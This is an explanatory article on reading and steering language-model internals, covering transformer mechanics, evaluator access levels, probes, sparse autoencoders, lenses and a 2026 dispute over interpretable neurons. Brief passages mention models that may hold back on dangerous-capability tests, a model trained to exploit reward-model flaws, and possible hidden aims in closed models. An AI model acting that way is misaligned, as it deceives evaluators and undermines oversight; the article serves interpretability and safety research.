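# Observing and directing running AI systems: tools for reading internal states, questioning models and adjusting them

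## What it means to observe and to direct a running AI system

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as software agents that write code or operate a computer. Their inner rules are not written by hand but come from a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the predictions become good. Training produces no explanation of what these numbers do, so a company can own and run a model without knowing why it gave a particular answer.

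Observing a running AI system means finding out what is going on inside it, by measuring its internal states or by asking it questions. Directing it means deliberately changing what it does. Researchers can now read a good deal of what happens inside a model, but they often cannot use what they read to change its behaviour.

### One token's path through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model then predicts one token at a time. The easiest way to understand how a transformer works is to follow a single token through it, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) do in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*.

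The first step, embedding, is a table lookup. Every token in the vocabulary has its own row of numbers, called a vector, and when the word "bank" appears in a sentence, the model retrieves the row for "bank". At this stage the vector is the same whether the sentence is about a river or a mortgage. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives default settings for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), with a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

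This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Those Olmo settings specify 32 layers, each with two parts. The attention part has several heads that work in parallel. A head at the position of "bank" compares the vector there with the vectors at earlier positions, gives each position a score, and adds a mixture of information from the high-scoring ones. If "water", "mud" and "fish" came earlier, this step shifts the vector towards the riverbank sense. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), uses only the vector at one position. It multiplies that vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result back to the stream.

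Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write a layer as two additions. In words:

- vector after attention = vector before + sum of the heads' outputs
- vector after the layer = vector after attention + the MLP's output

After the last layer, the unembedding step uses one more matrix to turn the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The software picks a token from that distribution, not always the most likely one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. One trip through all the layers is called a forward pass.

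Because the heads and MLPs work by addition, the final vector is the original embedding plus everything they added. Researchers can therefore split the score for any word into one contribution per component, setting aside a normalisation step that rescales the vector. The residual stream is also the only channel through which components in different layers communicate, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out formally, so researchers know where to look if they want to read or alter information as it passes through the model.

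### Activations and weights

Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing an input, including the residual stream, the attention scores and the outputs inside the MLPs, and they change with every input. Weights are the numbers in the embedding table and the matrices. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every input. With the Olmo settings above, the residual stream alone has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 activations per token, counting its value after each layer, or about 131 million for a page of a thousand tokens.

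According to Beckmann and Queloz, a concept is encoded in a model's weights and becomes evident in its activations. Their main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers at the AI company Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature is an entry in a learned dictionary of activation patterns, and this one became active when the bridge came up in several languages and in pictures. The disposition to respond to the bridge is always in the weights, even when the input is unrelated, but the activation occurs only when something in the input triggers it.

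A recording of a model's activations shows only how it processed the inputs that somebody tried. The weights determine how the model processes every possible input, but nobody can understand that processing simply by reading them.

### Two senses of "running", and the training loop

When a deployed model receives a request, it makes one forward pass for each token it writes, then stops. Its weights do not change. The text carries over from one token to the next, though the software usually also stores some activations to avoid computing them twice. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes the model's memory as a sliding window over the text so far.

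Training changes a model's weights. The software draws a batch of text, and the model predicts each next token in it. The loss measures how bad those predictions were. For each token, the software calculates the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then averages the results over the batch. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The software then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. The optimiser uses the gradient to make a small change to all the weights in the direction that should lower the loss. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of this step. The process then repeats with the next batch.

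A batch is only a sample, so its gradient is a noisy estimate, and how much noise is tolerable depends on how far training has progressed. Early on, even a small batch shows clearly which way to move. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), an account of building an open search system, describes a training run that therefore started with 262,144 tokens per step and doubled the batch three times, to 2,097,152, without changing the learning rate. Each increase cut the noise much as a lower learning rate would have. The error on held-out text moved abruptly at the changes, with a brief spike at the first and a sudden drop.

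Training software periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and usually of the optimiser's state (in most optimisers, a running record of recent gradients). Researchers who study how abilities develop depend on these checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 21 from the first training stage of an Olmo 3 model, from step 0 to step 1,413,814. Published checkpoints can be incomplete. The developers of the training runs examined in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), for example, had not released the optimiser's state. The weights alone are enough to run a model or train it further, but not to continue the original run exactly.

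A long training run can also stop and restart. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the initial pretraining of the larger model took about 9.5 days on 512 processors and another 35 days on 1,024, including restarts after crashes. According to Ai2's announcement of the same models, also titled *Olmo 3* (2025), the team resumed a reinforcement learning run (training on rewards for good answers) after the release, continued it for 21 more days, and published the result as Olmo 3.1. Reinforcement learning also blurs the two senses of running, because the model has to write answers to earn rewards, and Ai2's software updates the weights while the model is still writing.

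### Four places to act

The position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) discusses why research into the workings of models so rarely changes practice. It sorts interventions by what they affect: training data, training decisions, the model's input, its weights, or its activations at run time. If training data and training decisions are grouped together, a person can intervene in four places.

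| Place | Example | How fast it takes effect | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | An instruction in the prompt | At the next token | While the text stays in the conversation | Delete the text or start a new conversation |
| Activations | Adding a vector to the residual stream | Within the same forward pass | While the code keeps applying it | Switch the code off |
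| Weights | Fine-tuning (a short extra round of training), or a direct edit | As soon as the changed copy loads; making it takes seconds to days | In every conversation, until someone replaces the copy | Reload the saved original |
| Training process | Different data, reward or learning rate | Over many optimiser steps, so hours to weeks | In the resulting weights and any model trained from them | Go back to an earlier checkpoint and redo the steps since |

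All four methods ultimately work by changing activations. A prompt changes them through the embeddings, and a weight edit changes the function that computes them. The methods differ in how long the intervention stays in place and who else it affects.

Steering means changing a model's activations during a forward pass without changing its weights. Anthropic's researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet by holding its Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its usual maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model normally answered that it had none, but under steering it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. For a short time, Anthropic let the public talk to a model steered in this way. Removing the intervention restores the original model exactly, but if the transcript stays, the model continues from text in which it has already claimed to be a bridge. Similarly, if someone deletes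 a prompt halfway through a conversation, the replies it influenced remain in the transcript.

Changes to a model's weights affect every user at once and leave no visible trace in the text. Restoring the old weights is easy if a copy was saved, but it also discards any improvements the change made. Orgad and colleagues argue for "surgical" edits to the components responsible for a flaw, because retraining the model is expensive and can introduce new problems, but they concede that such edits are not yet fully practical.

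Changes to the training process take time to show results. Someone who alters the data may have to wait thousands of steps to learn whether it helped, and by then the rest of the model has changed too.

### Observability and controllability

Control engineers named these two problems, observability and controllability, long before language models existed. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, described the state of a system as the least one needs to know about its past to predict how that past will affect its future. For moving bodies, the state is their positions and momenta. A system is observable if someone can work out its state from measurements of its outputs. It is controllable if inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. Friedland's textbook chapter, *Controllability and Observability*, stresses that a system is not controllable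 if inputs can drive it only into some states.

Neither property implies the other, as Friedland's mechanical examples show. In the first, two carts sit on a track with a spring between them and a device on board that can push them apart or pull them together. An observer can see where both carts are, and so where their centre of mass is. But the device can't control the centre of mass, because every push on one cart comes with an equal and opposite push on the other. In the second, an outside force can move a single mass to any position, but the only instrument is a speedometer. The position can't be observed, because speed readings can't correct a mistake about where the mass started.

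Kalman proved that every linear system divides into four parts, some of which may be empty: one that is both controllable and observable, one that is only controllable, one that is only observable, and one that is neither. He also proved that experiments which start a system from rest, feed in inputs and record outputs identify only the part that is both controllable and observable. Two systems can therefore differ in all three other parts and still produce the same outputs in every such experiment.

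For language models, the terms are an analogy. A transformer is not linear, and it works on discrete tokens in discrete steps, whereas classical control theory uses continuous quantities. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) explains this second difference and treats the prompt as a control input. People who want to direct a model also usually want it to stop doing some particular thing, rather than to set its whole state. The terms fit more literally for Mamba, an architecture built around a state-space system of the kind engineers use. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey, describes versions of Mamba with controllability and observability designed in.

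Applying the definition strictly can even mislead. Liu and colleagues prove that an ordinary language model is observable if the full text is visible, because the text determines the activations. This holds even though infinitely many internal states could produce the same next word, but it fails if there is a hidden system prompt, meaning instructions from the operator that the user cannot see. The result is also less useful to an observer than it seems, because recomputing the activations requires the weights, which most users of commercial models do not have, and produces only a very long list of unlabeled numbers.

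The carts are probably the most useful part of the analogy, because a researcher may likewise measure some quantity inside a model very accurately and have no input that moves it as intended. Researchers have measured cases of this in language models. Friedland distinguishes the carts, which are uncontrollable whatever their masses and whatever the spring, from a certain electrical bridge circuit, whose voltage stops responding to the input only when the components balance exactly. A small adjustment to the circuit restores control. When an attempt to change a language model fails, the researcher often can't tell which of these situations applies.

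### No access, no understanding, no means of change

People who call AI models black boxes may be complaining about quite different things.

Orgad and colleagues observe that most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations, so these methods are largely confined to models whose developers publish the weights. But the safety worries that motivate much of the research concern powerful proprietary models, whose internals outsiders cannot access.

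The developers of those models can inspect their internals but still do not understand what they see. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeats his colleague Chris Olah's saying that these systems are "grown more than they are built". Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

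Researchers also lack an effective way to change models using what they observe. Amodei imagines knowing every concept and circuit in a model, asks "So what?", and grants that a gap remains between theory and practical value. The evidence so far supports him. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark on which ordinary prompting and fine-tuning often steered models better than interpretability-based methods did. They also report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were marked as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer.

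Access, understanding and control do not always come together or in that order. A user with a good prompt may get exactly the behaviour they want without access or understanding. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, or a developer willing to run it, but nobody has to know which mechanism it changed. Publishing a model's weights gives outsiders access without improving anyone's understanding. A more accurate detector may improve understanding but provide no new way to intervene.

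## Why researchers often cannot see a system's internal states

### Closed models return only text

Most people who study a commercial model do not have a copy of it. They send text to the company's servers and get text back, sometimes with the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. This reveals very little of what happened inside the model. With a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, as in the Olmo settings described earlier, each token of a reply can carry at most about 16 bits of information. The residual stream behind that token has 131,072 numbers, or about 2.1 million bits at 16 bits each.

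Companies let some outside evaluators see more than this. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts this access into black-box, grey-box and white-box levels. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses similar levels, each including the one before, and adds a separate category for material other than the model.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can do with it |
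|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs | Test behaviour and question the model |
| Grey-box | Also some internals, such as token probabilities and selected activations, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Study the activations provided, and run more of the automated searches for inputs that defeat safeguards |
| White-box | Also all activations, the weights and the architecture | Use any interpretability method |
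| Outside-the-box | Source code, training data and the company's internal test results | Check how the company built and tested the model |

Evaluators often get only black-box access, and the developer decides whether they get even that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) describes access to internals, source code and training data as "highly limited". Some companies do not say whom they give access to. Google DeepMind, for example, frequently mentions outside assessments without naming who carried them out.

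In black-box tests, a released product's guardrails can hide what the model can do, and limits on the number of requests may leave an evaluator with too few results for reliable statistics. When a model fails a dangerous task, the evaluator may not know whether it lacked the ability or held back. Access to the reasoning the model writes before its answer helps distinguish the two, although this reasoning doesn't include everything that affects the answer.

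The developers face none of these restrictions. Orgad and colleagues mention that Anthropic analysed internal activations during a safety audit of Claude in 2025. But outsiders who want to do similar work mostly have to use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

How much this limits researchers depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Estimates of the gap range from about four to about ten months, depending mainly on the tests used.

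In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that open-weight models lag the frontier by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Between January and May, it had found an average lag of four months on its general capability index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Public benchmarks may understate the lag, however. According to *How far behind are open models*, it is four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones.

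A few months is a short time in academic research. But these figures compare abilities, and an open model with the same scores as a closed one is still a different model. If a closed model has a peculiar habit or a hidden aim, the cause lies in its own weights, so studying an open model will not reveal it. The figures also leave out any model that a company has built but not released.

Researchers who are allowed to download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 TB, which would fill 25 processors with 80 GB of memory each, and processing text takes additional memory.

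### Serving software throws activations away

Even a company that runs its own model normally has no record of the model's past internal states. The software that serves users holds a layer's activations in memory until the next computation has used them, then overwrites them. It keeps some vectors derived from them longer (the "keys" and "values" that attention heads use to draw information from earlier tokens), but usually only for a limited time.

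A simple sum explains why nobody keeps everything. Take a model with 80 layers and a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide, and store each number in 2 bytes:

- one token: 80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB
- one million tokens: about 1.3 TB

The text needs no more than about 4 bytes per token, so the recording is over 300,000 times as large. A service that processed 10,000 tokens a second would have to write about 13 GB every second. These figures count only the residual stream. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with these dimensions, also has 28,672 neurons (the intermediate numbers inside an MLP) in each layer, and saving those would add 4.6 MB per token.

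Researchers can avoid most of this storage if they know in advance what they want to measure. Saving the activations from a single layer takes 16 KB per token, or about 16 GB per million tokens. If a small classifier reads the activations as they pass and the software saves only its score, a million tokens take 2 MB, but researchers cannot later use those scores to answer a new question. They can instead save the text and run it through the same weights again, which reproduces the activations apart from small rounding differences. This takes less storage but more computing, and it only works if the company has kept the exact version of the model and everything in its input, including any hidden instructions.

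Researchers use hooks to capture activations before they disappear. A hook is code attached to a chosen point in the model. Each time the computation reaches that point, the hook receives the current activations and can copy or replace them before the computation continues. Software built for speed makes this harder. FlashAttention, a widely used routine for computing attention, computes the scores in small blocks and never writes out the full table, so a hook has no complete set of scores to copy.

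Several free tools make hooks easier to use:

- **TransformerLens** is a programming library that Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, started in 2022. It loads many open models into a common format with named hook points throughout, so that a researcher can save every activation from a short prompt with one command. The researcher normally needs a machine large enough to run the model.
- **nnsight** lets a researcher write ordinary code that says which activations to save or change, then runs that code inside the model. It can do so on the researcher's own machine or send the code to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded American service that hosts large open models. The code runs next to the model and only the requested results travel back, so a student with a laptop can experiment on a model that fills a rack of processors.
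- **Neuronpedia** is a website where people can look up individual neurons and features, see the texts that activate them most strongly, and try some of them on text of their own. It requires no programming, but visitors can only examine models and features that somebody has already prepared.

None of these gives anyone access to a closed model, and they also require a lot of work from the user. According to Orgad and colleagues, people outside the field rarely adopt interpretability methods, especially when something simpler will do, partly because the methods rely on specialised libraries that require knowledge of model internals.

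### Numbers without labels

Even a researcher with the weights, the hardware and a hook at every point in the model gets only a list of unlabeled numbers. The obvious way to label them is to take one neuron at a time and see what it responds to.

An MLP neuron computes one number, its activation, from the residual stream at one position. It multiplies this activation by a fixed vector, stored in the MLP's second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. If the neuron were active only for text about Colorado, a researcher could simply label it "Colorado."

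Many neurons, however, seemed to respond to several unrelated things, and researchers called these neurons polysemantic. The best-known example, a neuron in an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Under the superposition hypothesis, which became the main explanation, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by overlapping their representations. As *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, people often confuse the two, but superposition is one possible explanation for the polysemanticity that researchers observe.

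The hypothesis rests on a fact about geometry. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, at most 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Two random vectors of length 1 typically have an overlap, or dot product, of about 1/√4,096, which is 1/64. Suppose a model gives each of 100,000 concepts its own random direction, and 20 concepts are present at once, each with strength 1. Reading along the direction of one of them gives 1, plus noise of about √19/64 ≈ 0.07 from the other 19, which is small compared with the signal. If 2,000 concepts were present, the noise would be about 0.7 and the reading would be nearly useless.

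So overlap does little harm as long as few concepts occur together, and most concepts rarely do. Few sentences, for example, mention both the Golden Gate Bridge and tax law. But overlap would make individual neurons hard to interpret. Each concept would be a pattern spread over many neurons, each neuron would belong to many patterns, and the concepts that shared a neuron would have nothing in common except that they rarely occurred together.

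For several years, most of the field assumed that neurons are not the natural units of a network. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* called uninterpretable neurons "a serious roadblock" and presented learned features as a way past it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by researchers from many of the leading groups, still held that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, attention heads or layers. Many current tools therefore train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations in more readable units.

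### The 2026 dispute over single neurons

Evidence against this view had been building. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons were as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and used those neurons to trace how a model arrives at an answer. But the argument became public only in October, when someone who had helped establish the view retracted it.

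In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the AI startup Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that he and others misread the original evidence, much of which came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. According to a 2026 news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. In 2019 he and Chris Olah also found a car detector that fed into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean the network was storing "car" there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron retrieves it, and he knows of no second published example.

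He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer made sense, compared with 99–100% in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarse neurons, such as one for cars in general, and the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. This is probably his best evidence, although it comes from an image model, because under superposition a network short of neurons should start to combine unrelated things in the same neuron.

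For language models, Cammarata offers a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron can have a positive or a negative activation, and he calls each sign a "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. By contrast, a 2023 OpenAI project that he started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes most of the remaining mess to neurons developing in small steps. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

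Cammarata himself warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations the audit includes. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting poles also affects the figure, because a neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated function when negative would count as two clean poles.

His colleagues followed with firmer measurements in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they examined, then tested the descriptions:

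- A second model used them to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the damage from switching a neuron off, as a share of the damage that could be repaired, in the range where the neuron was strongly active.
- Text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

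The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because a rough description is often enough to beat random text. For example, "American states" would do quite well for a neuron that responds to Colorado. The simulation is a harder test, and the descriptions missed about a quarter of what mattered in it. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John. The inputs that activate it make it look polysemantic, and an automated description of those inputs does not mention the name.

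Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were more spread out. Making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly stood for related concepts. These results show that what a neuron adds can be simple even when many different things activate it. They don't contradict what earlier researchers saw, since the John neuron does respond to very different texts.

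However, readable neurons are not necessarily the best tools. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The first replies to Cammarata's essay were mixed, and the news report on it quotes several sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it little more than a hunch, though he was speaking before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because knowing what each part responds to is much less than knowing how millions of parts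 work together. Cammarata agrees that researchers don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

A later reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), took the 2.9% rise in loss as a fixed limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to stay within it. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, explaining one token from the largest model would require reading about 286,000 labels.

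The same reply suggests that the model Goodfire chose may have made neurons look unusually tidy. Tigges and colleagues left untouched the one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorted the tokens before the neurons received them. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated that check on Goodfire's model or tested the 90% claim.

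The results may also depend on which texts the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) would like to see the same tests run on gibberish, on jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards), and on puzzles whose rules the model must work out from the prompt. Researchers look inside models largely because models can behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations. The post proposes that an explanation should tell the researcher more than the prompt already does. It also notes that nobody outside the companies that build closed models knows whether the results hold for those models.

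Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons. If it were everywhere, she argues, the interference would produce too much noise. She also cites a method for splitting a model's weights into working parts, which found fewer parts in the MLPs than there are neurons, so neurons would not need to be shared between parts. The residual stream has much less room. In a model with 80 layers and 28,672 neurons per layer, 2.3 million neurons write to a stream only 8,192 numbers wide. If Linsefors is right, researchers could label every neuron and still find that concepts overlap in the residual stream, where many probes and steering methods operate.

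## Tools that read internal activations

Most tools for reading the residual stream start from its vector at one token and one layer, written *h* below. From *h*, a probe computes a single number, a sparse autoencoder produces a list of features, and a lens produces a ranked list of words. The newest tools produce sentences, which are the easiest of these outputs to read but the hardest to check.

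### Linear probes

A linear probe tests for one property that the researcher has chosen in advance, such as whether a text is in Spanish. The researcher collects texts, labels each one yes or no, runs them through the model and saves *h* for each. Logistic regression then finds a vector *w* and a number *b* to use in this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The dot product w·h multiplies each number in *h* by the matching number in *w* and adds up the results. If w·h + b is 0, the probability of "yes" is 0.5; if it is 2, the probability is about 0.88. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only *w* and *b* to reduce the same loss as in language-model training, with the correct label in place of the next token.

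With the Olmo settings used earlier, a probe consists of 4,097 numbers and takes very little computation to run. Labelling the examples takes much more work, and the labels can be misleading. If all the Spanish examples are recipes and all the English ones are news, the probe may detect recipes rather than Spanish. The probe also has to be scored on texts it did not train on, because a linear classifier with 4,097 adjustable numbers can fit almost any labelling of up to 4,097 examples, even a random one.

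A good score on new texts shows only that the information is present in *h*. Training finds a direction that separates the two labels, whether or not later layers use it. For instance, each token's embedding enters the residual stream at the start, so a probe may detect the word many layers later even if nothing there still depends on it. To find out whether the model uses a direction, the researcher has to change the activation and see what happens.

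### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels for training. It learns a dictionary of features from a large collection of activations, and researchers work out afterwards what each feature stands for. It has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

f = ReLU(E·h + b)

ĥ = D·f + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in *f* is the strength of one feature, each column of the matrix *D* is that feature's direction, and ĥ is the reconstruction of *h*. The dictionary is normally much larger than the vector, with perhaps 65,536 features for 4,096 numbers. Training reduces this loss:

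loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the numbers in f)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity term, which penalizes every active feature so that most stay at zero. Without it, the dictionary could reconstruct *h* in endless ways that nobody could interpret. The software usually also fixes the length of each column of *D* at 1. Otherwise, training could avoid the penalty by shrinking *f* and enlarging *D*.

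The sparsity term also causes errors. For a single feature with true strength *a* and estimated strength *f*, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2, or at f = 0 if that value is negative. With λ = 0.2, a concept of strength 1 comes out as 0.9, and a concept of strength 0.08 disappears. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest features, which avoids the shrinkage but still loses weak concepts. Someone who reads only the features can't see what they fail to reconstruct, though the model may still be using it.

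A dictionary can also lack a feature, especially for something rare in its training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on generic text for a model that other researchers had taught to exploit flaws in its reward model (the program that scores answers during training). The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes, one of the model's learned habits, but no clear feature for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

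The labels can be wrong too. People usually label a feature from the texts that activate it most, but the "John" neuron described earlier shows how little those texts may reveal about a feature's effect. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the inputs that activate a feature, which depend on the encoder, with the outputs it promotes, which depend on the decoder. It includes effects that pass through later parts of the model.

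Each SAE works for one place in one model, so covering a whole model means training many. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, reports that the Gemma Scope team, which built a large set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, described this as a barrier for researchers outside large labs.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

A lens uses the model's own vocabulary as its dictionary, so every direction already has a label. The simplest is the logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes *h* from a middle layer and treats it as if it were the final vector:

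logit lens(h) = softmax(U·norm(h))

Here *U* is the unembedding matrix and *norm* is the model's usual rescaling step. The result is a ranked list of tokens, and nothing needs training.

*J-Space* tries this on a small Gemma model with 34 layers and the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The prompt does not name the spider, so the model has to identify it to continue with "eight legs". In the lower layers, the lens gives words like "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

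The model may well have identified the spider earlier, in a form the logit lens cannot read. Suppose the middle layers store "spider" along one direction, the unembedding matrix reads it from a perpendicular one, and later layers move it from the first to the second. The logit lens will not detect "spider" until the later layers have moved it.

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026, corrects for this by estimating what the later layers usually do with each direction (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Its derivation has three steps.

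1. Add a small change δ to *h* at one position. It passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at that position and at later ones. For a small enough δ, the change in a final vector is approximately a matrix times δ. This matrix is the Jacobian, and each entry gives how much one number in the final vector changes per unit of change in one number in *h*.
2. The Jacobian depends on the text. In one prompt "spider" may lead to "eight", and in another to "web". Averaging over many prompts, over starting positions, and over all the positions from each start onwards removes most of what is particular to one prompt. The result is one matrix *J* per layer, which describes what an activation generally disposes the model to say, now or later.
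3. Multiply *h* by *J*, then apply the usual final steps:

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(U·norm(J·h))

If *J* is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. The third step is a rough approximation, because the Jacobian describes the effect of small changes but the lens applies it to the whole activation. This lens still works better than the logit lens on the spider prompt. "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first at layers 22 to 24.

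For each passage of text, fitting the lens takes one backward pass (the calculation that produces gradients) per number in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens but found that 10 passages worked almost as well. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda reports fitting a lens for a model with 397 billion weights in about an hour, using four passages and eight processors. Once a lens is fitted, each reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer, plus the unembedding. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models.

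An older method, the tuned lens, also uses one matrix per layer, but trains it to match the model's final prediction. It tends to skip the intermediate steps that researchers want to see. On a question that required the model to get from "Mars" to "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". Nanda explains that a trained matrix picks up everything that usually goes with a concept, including what later layers will compute from it. The Jacobian lens measures the effect of a tiny change, which is too small to trigger that later processing.

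Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts where they knew which unspoken word the model had to compute. The Jacobian lens recovered that word most reliably on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was small on two. It was also the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which the researchers consider a strength.

*J-Lens*, a post by a self-described beginner, compares the logit and Jacobian lenses on two versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The logit lens recovered the next token better at all 11 layers tested in the smaller version and at 22 of 23 in the larger. It also did better on tokens up to five places ahead, where the Jacobian lens should have an advantage. But both models are tiny by current standards, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Nanda and two colleagues reproduced several of Anthropic's findings on Qwen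 3.6 27B, so the Jacobian lens's poor results probably come from applying it to GPT-2.

Its limits are more serious when a researcher wants to rule something out:

- **Names.** The lens can only name concepts that are single tokens. "Blackmail" appears as "black". Anthropic's "template lens" handles longer words by averaging the activations that come just before each of about 12,700 words, but someone has to choose those words in advance.
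- **Relations.** A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model connects them.
- **Coverage.** At any one point, only about 25 lens directions are meaningfully active, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

A model can use information that never appears in the lens. When Gurnee and colleagues gave a model sentences in the past tense, a tense probe moved by six standard deviations, even though they had removed the active lens directions from the probe. The word "past" stayed far down the lens's list. The information that does appear in the lens matters especially for what a model can report about itself, which needs to be tested in separate experiments.

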